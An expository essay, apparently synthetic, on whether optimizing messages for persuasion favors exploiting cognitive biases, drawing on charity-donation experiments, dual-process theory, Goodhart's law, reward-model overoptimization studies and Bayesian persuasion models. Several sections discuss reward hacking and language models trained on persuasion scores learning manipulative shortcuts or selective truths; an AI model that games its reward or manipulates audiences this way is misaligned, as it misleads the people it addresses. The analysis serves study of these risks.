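# Does optimizing messages for persuasion select for exploiting cognitive biases?

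## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

Optimizing a message means producing many versions, measuring how much each one changes what an audience believes or does, and keeping the one that scores best. Advertisers, newsrooms, charities and political campaigns do this, and developers of language models can do it automatically by training a model on the score. Psychologists have long held that people sometimes agree with a message because its reasons are good, and sometimes because of features that have no bearing on its truth, such as an easy style or a confident tone. The question is whether selecting for high scores tends to favor good reasons or these other features, and whether the answer changes if someone first discards every version that contains a false statement or a bad inference.

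The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a search of this kind. Their post *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) describes the contest, which offered $1,000 for an argument that would get research participants to give more to charity than a control group did. Schwitzgebel had reason to expect little, because in earlier experiments, he wrote in Nautilus, moving stories about rescued children raised donations but philosophical arguments never did.

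*What types of argument convince people* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes a later test of all ninety entries on about 9,000 people. Each person read one argument, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to one of six charities. Readers of the best argument gave $4.88 on average, against $3.40 for everyone else. Some of that lead is probably luck, because only about 100 people read each argument and gifts had a standard deviation of about $3. By a rough calculation, the top argument would come out about 75 cents above the average even if all ninety were equally good.

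Coders marked each text for twenty features to see what the successful ones had in common. Texts that mentioned children drew $3.76, while the others drew $3.26. Citing studies or news reports made no detectable difference, and texts that answered counterarguments did slightly worse ($3.29 against $3.45). The features overlapped heavily, so these simple comparisons are tentative. The preprint on the same experiment, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, identifies three features associated with larger gifts: mentioning children, naming the specific impact of a donation, and stressing that a large benefit costs little. The last two are clearly reasons to give. Mentioning children is harder to classify. It can be a reason to give, because a child who survives has a whole life ahead, but children also move people whether or not the argument is good.

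### Scores, searches and checks

The average gift in this experiment is a persuasion metric, a number that scores a message by its effect on an audience. Many experiments instead use attitude change, which is how much a message changes people's stated agreement with a claim, measured against a control group that did not receive it. Clicks and ratings are easier to collect, but ratings of how convincing a message is measure its perceived persuasiveness, which can differ from its effect on people's opinions.

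The simplest way to select on a metric is best-of-n, which means producing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Schwitzgebel's experiment amounts to best-of-90. Selection strength is how extensively a process searches for high scores, measured, for example, by the number of candidates compared or training steps taken. Asking people about every candidate is slow and expensive, so engineers use substitutes. A reward model is trained to predict the score a message would get. A simulated audience consists of language models that play the people to be persuaded.

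Reinforcement learning not only selects among messages but also adjusts the model that writes them, making high-scoring kinds of message more likely. Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards the shift in belief regardless of how it came about. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, suggest that such training could discover new shortcuts to persuading people, including some that developers would not understand. They add that click-through rates and similar figures could provide large amounts of feedback. The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it.

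A logical check rejects messages that contain invalid inferences or false statements before anyone scores them for persuasive effect. It doesn't change the scoring, so the highest-scoring message that passes still wins, whatever made its score high. Messages that pass can differ in wording, length, order, tone and choice of facts.

### Two routes to agreement

Dual-process psychology provides the usual explanation of why a message might persuade through something other than its arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as the speaker's credentials or attractiveness. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes much the same distinction. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that systematic processing requires both the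 ability and the motivation to think about the issue, while heuristic processing requires neither and relies on cues that are easy to notice.

A classic experiment shows the difference. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates a recorded case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers varied three things:

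- Half the students read that the exam might start the following year, the other half that it would be ten years away.
- Half heard eight strong arguments, such as statistics on achievement scores at other universities, and half heard eight weak ones, such as a friend of the author who took an exam like this and now had a prestigious post.
- The report came either from a high-school class or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education.

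The Carnegie label produced significantly more agreement than the high-school label among students whom the exam could not affect. The label made no significant difference to students who might have to take the exam, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to them than to the first group. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) later found, similarly, that when a task was unimportant to people, the credibility of the source alone determined their attitudes, however strong the message was.

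If this is right, the messages a search finds should depend on who scores them. Readers with a stake in the issue will push the search towards arguments, while bored readers will push it towards cues. People who read one text for a small payment may well be closer to the bored readers.

Petty and colleagues chose as their strong arguments those that drew mostly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest. An argument could therefore count as strong even if it contained a fallacy, as long as most readers missed it. Central-route persuasion relies on arguments that people find good on reflection, and these are not always sound.

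The other detail concerns quantity. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and that the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can be a cue, since a reader can see that there are many without weighing any. Information density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, whether true or false) is ambiguous in the same way. A dense message may persuade because people weigh the claims or because there seem to be so many of them.

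Some psychologists reject the division altogether. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from either to a conclusion in the same way. Even in two-route theories, what counts as a peripheral cue depends on the situation. According to the textbook outline at A First Look, Petty and Cacioppo insist that nobody can compile a list of strictly peripheral cues. So an investigator can't determine what a winning message exploits just by counting its credentials and adjectives.

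### Falsehoods, one-sided truths and non-rational levers

Critics of persuasion often treat three practices as the same, even though a logical check gives very different results for each. Schwitzgebel's best-performing text can help distinguish them. It mainly argues that distance should not excuse inaction, because almost everyone agrees that they should rescue a child drowning in front of them and most people believe all lives have equal worth. It also claims that a $5 donation "can save a life" by buying one mosquito net.

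The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that one $7.2 million grant in 2020 would provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, which is around $4,500 a life, or roughly one life for every 940 nets. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* gives more recent figures of $6 for a net and about $5,000 for a life. A claim that each $5 saves a life would therefore be false, and a competent check would reject it. The text says "can", which makes the line defensible because any given net might be the one that prevents a death. But it leaves out the cost per life, so the reader comes away with a price that is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. A check that examines sentences one at a time will miss this kind of selective truth, because each sentence is defensible on its own.

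The text also opens in capital letters, promises that the next few paragraphs "will change you", and puts FIVE DOLLARS beside the price of a large cappuccino. The comparison with coffee is arguably a reason, since it reminds readers how little they would give up. A non-rational lever is a feature of a message that changes attitudes without bearing on whether the claim is true or well supported. The capitals are one if they moved anyone, but nobody tested the text without them. Other candidates are needless decimal places, a confident tone, and fluency, which is how easily people read and understand a message. A text can be true, complete and valid and still contain such a lever, so checking its logic does not remove it.

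The best-known definitions in the field use different categories. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts an output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and lists cherry-picking separately, with anchoring and default options, under alterations of the "choice environment". This scheme suits the paper's purpose of ranking harms, but it is less suited to the present question because "manipulation" includes both lies that a check would catch and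 uses of bias that it would miss.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the health evidence and shames the client in the same session. Jones and Bergen also find no clear boundary, and give the selective use of facts as an example. An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily manipulative, because El-Sayed and colleagues allow that sound deliberation includes relevant feelings, and fear of a real danger is one.

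### When is a shortcut a bias?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding without full analysis. Under the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, a cognitive bias is a systematic and predictable error that results from relying on a heuristic. Researchers have long disputed when a heuristic should be called a bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, complain that "heuristics and biases" became a single phrase from the 1970s because virtually every experiment in that tradition set out to show people violating some standard of rationality. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer argues that many so-called biases are functional in the real world.

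Trust in a confident speaker is a good test case for the dispute. Where people who know more also sound more confident, a listener who trusts the more confident speaker will be right more often than one who ignores confidence, and will save a lot of time. Petty and colleagues cite a similar idea, that scrutinizing every message one receives in a day may itself be irrational. In their own data, cue and substance were hard to separate, because students reasonably inferred the speaker's competence from the content. Those who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, and those who heard the weak ones at 4.9, a wider gap than the Carnegie label produced.

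Such a shortcut depends on a link between the cue and the truth, and that link weakens when senders select messages for the cue. All ninety charity texts argued for the same conclusion, so differences in their scores can reflect how well they conveyed real reasons, or something else. We can use the idea of a lever without first settling who is rational by asking whether a reader who knew how the winning text had come out on top would still give a particular feature weight. Such a reader would still give weight to the cost of a net, but not to the capitals. The test won't decide every case (children remain a difficult case), but it places the fault in the relation between the feature and the claim, and leaves open whether the reader was foolish to respond.

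### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that optimizing messages for persuasion exploits cognitive biases can mean three things, and people often cite evidence for a weaker version as if it supported a stronger one.

The existence claim is that optimization sometimes finds features that persuade by non-rational means, and one clean case would establish it. Researchers could remove the suspect feature from a winning message, keep every fact and inference, and try both versions on new people. If the version without the feature reliably persuaded less, the search had found such a feature. Only a long run of searches in which removing suspect features never made the winner less persuasive would count against the claim. I would be surprised if the claim were false, but even if it is true, we can infer little from it about what the next search will find.

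The comparative claim is that optimized messages rely on levers more than unoptimized writing does. Testing it requires a baseline, because people used capitals and sad stories before anyone tested messages. The claim would gain support if the winning messages' advantage over ordinary candidate messages shrank once an experimenter removed the levers from both. It would count against the claim if the winning messages contained more relevant evidence than the average candidate message and used levers no more.

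The charity studies give only mixed support to the claim that optimizing messages for persuasion selects for exploiting cognitive biases. Schwitzgebel's early arguments failed to raise donations, but five arguments preselected as promising raised them by about $1 over a control text, so selecting among reasoned appeals can produce ones that work. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found no significant difference between a philosophical argument and a well-tested emotional appeal. This doesn't prove that the two are equally effective, and donation totals can't show whether readers followed the argument or responded to something else in the text.

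Parallel updating would also count somewhat against the claim. This is when people with opposed prior views move in the same direction, by similar amounts, after seeing the same information. It suggests that they are responding to the information and not just defending their side. But a technique that exploits a bias both groups share would produce the same pattern, so the experimenter has to vary the information while holding the style fixed.

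The claim about scaling, that optimization relies more on levers the harder it searches, is the most demanding. Testing it means running the same search at several strengths, such as best of 4, best of 40 and best of 400, on the same topics and with comparable audiences, and measuring how much of the winner's effect remains at each strength after its levers are removed. If the remaining share falls as the search gets harder, that would support the claim, while a steady or rising share would count against it. A rise in false statements would instead be evidence that the search was selecting lies, which a logical check could in principle stop. To isolate levers, the experimenter has to apply that check at every strength, screen for misleading omissions, and see whether the share still falls.

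## Formal models of selection: what Goodhart's law predicts for persuasion

As the search intensifies, levers may supply a growing share of the winning message's effect. Simple probability models show that this depends on how much reasons and levers vary across candidate messages, and on the kind of variation.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection with a goal. Here, the goal is a message with strong reasons, and the measure is attitude change. Many campaigns would settle for attitude change, but we use strong reasons as the goal so that we can judge whether optimization has found good arguments or something else.

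Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure equals the goal plus something unrelated. A tester who picks the message that moved readers most will probably get good reasons, but also an unusually catchy style and a lucky sample of readers, so the reasons will be weaker than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is merely the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and that the term "Goodhart" suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some force, because the winning message still has better reasons than the average candidate.

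In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches messages unlike those in which people first observed the connection between the proxy and the goal. Among ordinary drafts, those that cite more studies may well have better evidence, and readers may be right to trust them more. But a long enough search will find a draft with sixty mostly irrelevant citations that impresses anyone who doesn't check them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

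Causal Goodhart requires someone to change messages as well as choose among them. Suppose experts sign messages only when the evidence is good, so that signed messages persuade more. An editor who notices this and adds an expert's name to every draft may increase attitude change without improving the reasons the drafts give.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. An agency whose fee depends on measured attitude change could write messages that hint at which survey answer will count as a change. Readers would give that answer and the agency would collect its fee, although nobody had changed their mind.

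### Reasons plus levers

Let each candidate's score be R + L, where R is the strength of its reasons and L is the contribution of its non-rational levers, both measured relative to the average candidate. Suppose R and L are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for R and 0.5 for L, so that candidates differ twice as much in their reasons as in their levers.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The best of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 1.82. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that each source contributes to such a gain in proportion to its variance. On average, R therefore supplies 1/1.25, or 80%, of the winner's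 score (about 1.46), and L supplies 20% (about 0.36).

That rule does not depend on the number of candidates. The best of 4 has an R of about 0.92 and an L of about 0.23, and the best of 400 has an R of about 2.65 and an L of about 0.66, so the ratio is four to one in both cases. The gains grow slowly with the number of candidates. According to the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the best of a million normal draws is only about 4.87 standard deviations above the mean, roughly three times as far as the best of 12.

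In this model, a harder search finds more levers but also better reasons, and levers never come to dominate. This conflicts with a common description of strong optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that high scores go with real quality early in training, but that superficial correlates of quality dominate the score once optimization has moved into unfamiliar territory. We have to change one of the model's assumptions to get that result.

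L also measures only differences between candidates. If every draft opened in capital letters, the capitals might strongly influence readers, but selection would not have contributed to that effect.

### The winner's true effect

Real scores also contain luck, as those of the charity texts did. If we add a third component for chance, independent of the others and with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 12 scores about 2.44. Of that, 1.09 comes from reasons, 0.27 from levers and 1.09 from luck. The winner's real effect is 1.36, so the tester has overestimated it by about 80%, even though each score on its own was unbiased.

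Measurement noise weakens selection for persuasive messages, but it does not change how much of the gain in persuasion comes from reasons relative to levers such as a catchy style. Retesting the winning message on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. However, a catchy style will move new readers much as it moved the original ones. A successful replication therefore shows that a message persuades, but not whether its reasons are responsible.

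### What a logical check changes

Suppose a logical check leaves the remaining candidates nearly equal in their reasons, so that the standard deviation of R drops from 1 to 0.3 while that of L stays at 0.5. The variance of the scores is now 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, with the 0.25 coming from levers. The best of 12 candidates that pass has an L of about 0.70, nearly double the earlier figure, but its R is only about 0.25 above the average of the messages that pass. Levers supply about 74% of the gain because the remaining candidates vary more in levers than in reasons.

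Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in schools as a form of causal Goodhart. Scores on two tests are correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains every student in test-taking, students differ less in that skill, and the correlation between the scores probably weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse.

A logical check doesn't necessarily make things worse either, because it may raise the average quality of the reasons. But the average has to rise by about 1.2, more than one standard deviation of R in the original pool, for the winner's reasons to be as strong as they would have been without the check. The check may not raise it that much, since many true and valid messages give only weak reasons.

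Other checks have much milder effects. Suppose a check rejects only the half of drafts with the weakest reasons, and the writers continue until 12 pass, which takes about 24 drafts. Because drafts with weak reasons seldom win, the winner will nearly always be the draft that would have won among all 24 without the check, with an R of about 1.74 and an L of about 0.44. The narrow case is more likely when all the drafts draw on the same facts. A campaign that gives its writers one approved list of claims and asks for forty versions probably comes close to it.

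The check also removes persuasive lies. If falsehoods add a further independent component with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.33 of the score of the best of 12 comes from them. A perfect check reduces that to zero and strengthens selection on the remaining components, so R rises from about 1.33 to 1.46 and L from about 0.33 to 0.36. How much further a check favors levers depends on how much the surviving candidates still differ in their reasons.

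### Rare tricks and rare arguments

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, but real levers may be concentrated in a few drafts. Suppose that 99 drafts in 100 contain no lever and one contains a trick worth 5 units. The standard deviation of L is still about 0.5. The trick appears in about 11% of searches with 12 candidates and about 98% of searches with 400. When it appears, a message that contains it nearly always wins, even if its reasons are poor.

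It is just as easy to imagine the reverse, where levers follow the original normal distribution, one draft in 100 contains a decisive argument worth 10 units, and the arguments in the other drafts are all equally weak. The standard deviation of R is still about 1. The table shows the share of the winner's gain that comes from levers in each case.

| Candidates | Both normal | Rare trick | Rare argument |
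|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| 12 | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| 40 | 20% | 52% | 19% |
| 400 | 20% | 83% | 5% |

The three columns have nearly the same standard deviations but different trends. An experimenter who tried only 12 candidates could not tell from the share alone which trend a larger search would follow.

The rare trick also worsens the winner's reasons. The winner's average R reaches about 1.5 at around 25 candidates, then falls to about 0.8 at 200, while the score keeps rising. R recovers in much larger searches because several drafts then contain the trick, and the one with the best reasons among them wins.

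That recovery depends on there being only one size of trick. If the strength of tricks is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, a rarer and much stronger trick always remains to be found. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score made up of a true value and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the required score without limit brings the expected true value back to its average. The message that wins an extremely hard search would then offer reasons no better, on average, than a randomly chosen draft. If the error is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

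In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the case in which the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy and optimization remains useful. If excellent arguments are rarer and more powerful than excellent tricks, searching harder for persuasive messages should therefore find better arguments.

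The direct evidence on tails comes from reward models, which may differ from people. Kwa and colleagues used one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret, and a search for high-scoring strings found nothing dramatic. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, but warn that future reward sources may differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

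The choice of persuasion metric also matters. A 100-point attitude scale limits how much any one trick can raise a message's score, because nobody can move more than 100 points. Share counts have no such limit, so selecting on them leaves more room for a rare, extremely effective trick.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original way of writing, hoping to limit such failures. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not work when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can write normally almost all the time and produce an extremely high-scoring message just often enough to raise its average score.

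### Overoptimization curves

The usual measure of selection strength for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is meant to give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of messages from what the writer would produce unselected. The formula gives 1.57 for the best of 12, 4.99 for the best of 400, and 3.51 for the winner among Schwitzgebel's ninety charity texts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and can overstate the divergence. For example, if a writer can produce only a handful of different messages, adding candidates soon stops shifting the distribution, but the formula's value keeps growing.

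Gao and colleagues used this measure to study what happens when a search goes too far. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to select responses or to train a model to produce them, and then scored the results with the large reward model.

As optimization got stronger, the large model's scores first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, best-of-n scores followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), and reinforcement learning scores followed d(α − β ln d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the scores declined more gradually. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it accurately predicted scores for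 searches of up to 60,000.

The normal model with independent parts cannot produce a decline, because the goal always rises with the score in that model. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that error and quality depend on each other, and that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

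Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and that smaller models extrapolate more from simple features such as length. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a theoretical model to derive a "Goldilocks' Law", under which optimizing a flawed measure of the goal can improve on the status quo if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough, but causes catastrophe if the optimizer is sufficiently capable.

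*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the attainable gain also depends on the amount of data. The gain grows roughly with the square root of either the selection strength or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. This formula fitted very well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. An organization that relies on real readers for comparisons will probably run out of data long before selection becomes extreme.

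These curves describe the gap between a reward model's predictions and whatever it was trained to predict, so they aren't evidence about manipulation. If a developer trains a reward model to predict attitude change, the curves don't show whether people changed their attitudes for good reasons. Past the peak, messages would suit the reward model's mistakes and persuade real people less, whether by exploiting their biases or by any other means.

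Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the judge's labels and what people actually want. For persuasion, that mismatch matters more than errors in predicting attitude change, because even a perfect predictor would reward messages that exploit cognitive biases. Measuring those errors requires testing the selected messages on real people.

### Assumptions that could fail

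The two-part model assumes that the strength of a message's reasons (R) is independent of its levers (L). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. For normal variables, its result implies that the share contributed by R is the variance of R plus the covariance of R and L, divided by the variance of the whole score. With the original numbers, a correlation of 0.5 between reasons and levers raises the levers' share from 20% to 29%, while a correlation of −0.5 reduces it to zero. In the second case, the search selects mainly for reasons, and the messages with the best reasons tend to have the fewest levers.

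A negative correlation between R and L is plausible wherever space is short, because a sentence used for a touching story can't also present evidence. Once a check has narrowed R to a standard deviation of 0.3, a correlation below −0.6 makes the winning message's reasons weaker than those of the average message that passed. This happens even though R and L are both normally distributed, so light tails don't prevent it.

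Other kinds of dependence can be as harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and optimizing the score drives the true value to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in outputs of middling quality. Strong optimization still returns the true value to its average. The equivalent in persuasion would be a showy style that suits a mediocre argument but not a very good one.

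Additivity may also fail. Bored readers may give reasons less weight, as the dual-process theories predict. If bored readers halve the weight of R in the score, levers supply half of the winner's gain instead of a fifth. If involved readers halve the weight of L instead, levers supply about 6%.

Levers may also multiply the effect of reasons instead of adding to it. A clear style, for example, might make a good argument much more persuasive by helping people understand it, but do nothing for an empty message. Removing that style would then weaken the message considerably, even though the argument persuaded people. Experimenters who remove a suspected lever need to vary the strength of the reasons too, or they will mistake this kind of help for exploitation.

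Finally, best-of-n can only choose from what the writer produces. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them appear 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The better one also scores higher, so the score looks trustworthy. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Best-of-n would select this third output in about 22% of searches among 12 candidates and 87% of searches among 100, but could never select it if the writer never produced it.

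Reinforcement learning relaxes this limit, because a trick that was rare at first can become common during training. But a language model trained on a lot of advertising may use the trick in every draft from the start. Selection would then add almost nothing to L, because L would hardly vary between drafts, but readers would be just as exposed to the trick.

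## Formal models of a rational audience: persuasion that needs no bias

A sender who decides which evidence an audience sees can get it to do what the sender wants, even if the audience responds only to reasons and makes no errors. Economists have modeled this since the early 1980s. Their models show how much of an optimizer's success could occur without any cognitive bias, and where a bias is required.

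### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts, as the prosecutor prefers.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome.

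Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

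No investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A judge who updates correctly cannot expect evidence to push her belief in a particular direction, so her beliefs after the investigation must average 0.3, where she started. In this investigation they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicts a share p of defendants and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, those cases contribute at least 0.5p to the average. So 0.5p cannot exceed 0.3, and p cannot exceed 0.6.

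By the same argument, the conviction rate under any standard of proof can be at most the prior probability of guilt divided by the certainty the judge requires. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants, only slightly more than the 30% she would convict if she knew the truth. The prosecutor's gain therefore depends heavily on how much certainty his audience requires to act.

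The judge has made no mistake in her reasoning, and she knows exactly what the prosecutor designed the investigation to do. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at the evidence. The investigation leaves her no worse off, but only the prosecutor benefits from it, and 30 innocent people are convicted.

### Why the choice of metric matters

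In this example, the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60% while the judge's average belief stays the same. An optimizer can therefore raise its score with a rational audience if it scores messages by an action people take only once their belief is strong enough, such as a vote or a purchase, but not if it scores them by average belief.

An average attitude change in an experiment does not always reveal a bias. The averaging rule holds over all the cases the audience might have faced, and it assumes that the audience's prior beliefs match how often such claims are true. People who start out too pessimistic about a vaccine should become more favorable, on average, when they see good evidence. A better test for bias would have senders argue both sides of many questions. Readers who have accurate priors and allow for the sender's motives would not, on average, move towards whichever side they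 happened to read. If they did, they would not be updating correctly.

The prosecutor also has the unusual power to commit to an investigation, and to disclosing its result, before he knows the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with real cases. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enroll anyone. Tobacco companies commission outside studies on smoking and may find it hard to suppress the results, but they can limit how precise the studies are. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that even for senders who lack this power, the model gives an upper limit on what they could gain from the same rational audience through any form of communication.

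*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption. In its example, a central bank sometimes releases whatever message a leader wants, and a firm must decide how much to invest without knowing whether this has happened. We can add the same complication to the courtroom. Suppose the judge knows that in some fraction of cases the prosecutor can replace the investigation's real result with one he likes. If that fraction is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can still obtain convictions 60% of the time by making the genuine investigation stricter. Beyond that, the evidence would point to guilt for too many innocent defendants, and the judge would never convict.

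### Withholding evidence

Unlike the prosecutor, a campaign that tests ninety messages about the same facts already has the facts and chooses which ones to mention. The campaign gains nothing from this choice if the audience is skeptical enough.

Suppose products vary in quality from 1 to 10, with every level equally common, and sellers can prove their product's quality or stay silent but cannot lie. If buyers treated silent sellers as average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more would speak up. The silent ones would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would speak up too. The average among the silent would fall to 2, then to 1.5, and in the end only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by speaking up. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived the corresponding result that customers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavorable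 to his product.

Unravelling requires a lot of the audience. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue that a decision-maker may not need competing advocates if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the advocates' preferences. If she is not, competition generally does not bring out all the relevant information, although it can help when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, as in a debate. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who relies on her doctor to tell her which factors should affect her choice of treatment. She can hardly suspect him of leaving out a factor she has never heard of. The winning charity text in Schwitzgebel's contest omitted the cost of saving a life. A reader who knew that charity evaluators publish such figures might wonder why, but most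 readers probably did not know.

Silence can also benefit a sender when the audience is fully rational but cannot tell whether the sender has anything to hide. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product occasionally gives no clear result, so buyers can't distinguish a silent seller with bad news from one with no news. If half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive, 60% of sellers stay silent, and one in six of those has a good product. Buyers therefore correctly give a silent seller's product a 17% chance of being good. That is higher than the true chance for products that failed the test, which is zero, and lower than the 50% chance for products whose tests were inconclusive. Buyers' average belief is again the same as before the test, at 50%.

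### Readers who infer too little

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Withholding would not have helped them if receivers had assumed the worst, but many receivers did not, at least until they had repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Ordinary people had thus worked out how far they could exploit the receivers' credulity, and a process that scored messages by attitude change would presumably end up exploiting it too, without anyone intending it. Most readers of advertisements never get the feedback that would correct them, because nobody shows them afterwards what the writer left out.

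This mistake does more damage as selection gets stronger. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a trial comes out favorable 80% of the time for a drug that works and 30% of the time for one that doesn't. The manufacturer runs several trials but can fit only one in its advertisement, so it shows a favorable trial if it has one. If the trial had been chosen in advance, readers could be 73% confident that the drug works after a favorable result and 22% confident after an unfavorable one. Readers who ignore the selection apply those figures to whatever trial they see.

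| Trials run | Useless drugs with a favorable trial to show | Confidence that the favorable trial justifies | Average confidence of readers who ignore the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 68% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% | 73% |

When there are 20 trials to choose from, a favorable result is almost no evidence, but readers who ignore the selection are as impressed as if it were the only trial. Every statement in the advertisement is true. Readers who know how many trials there were and allow for it stay at 50% on average in all three rows.

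### Interpretations made to fit

Senders can also persuade by offering an interpretation of the facts without changing them. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), everyone sees the same past data, and persuaders propose "models", or accounts of how the data came about. The audience adopts whichever model makes the data most probable, given its prior beliefs, and then updates correctly under that model.

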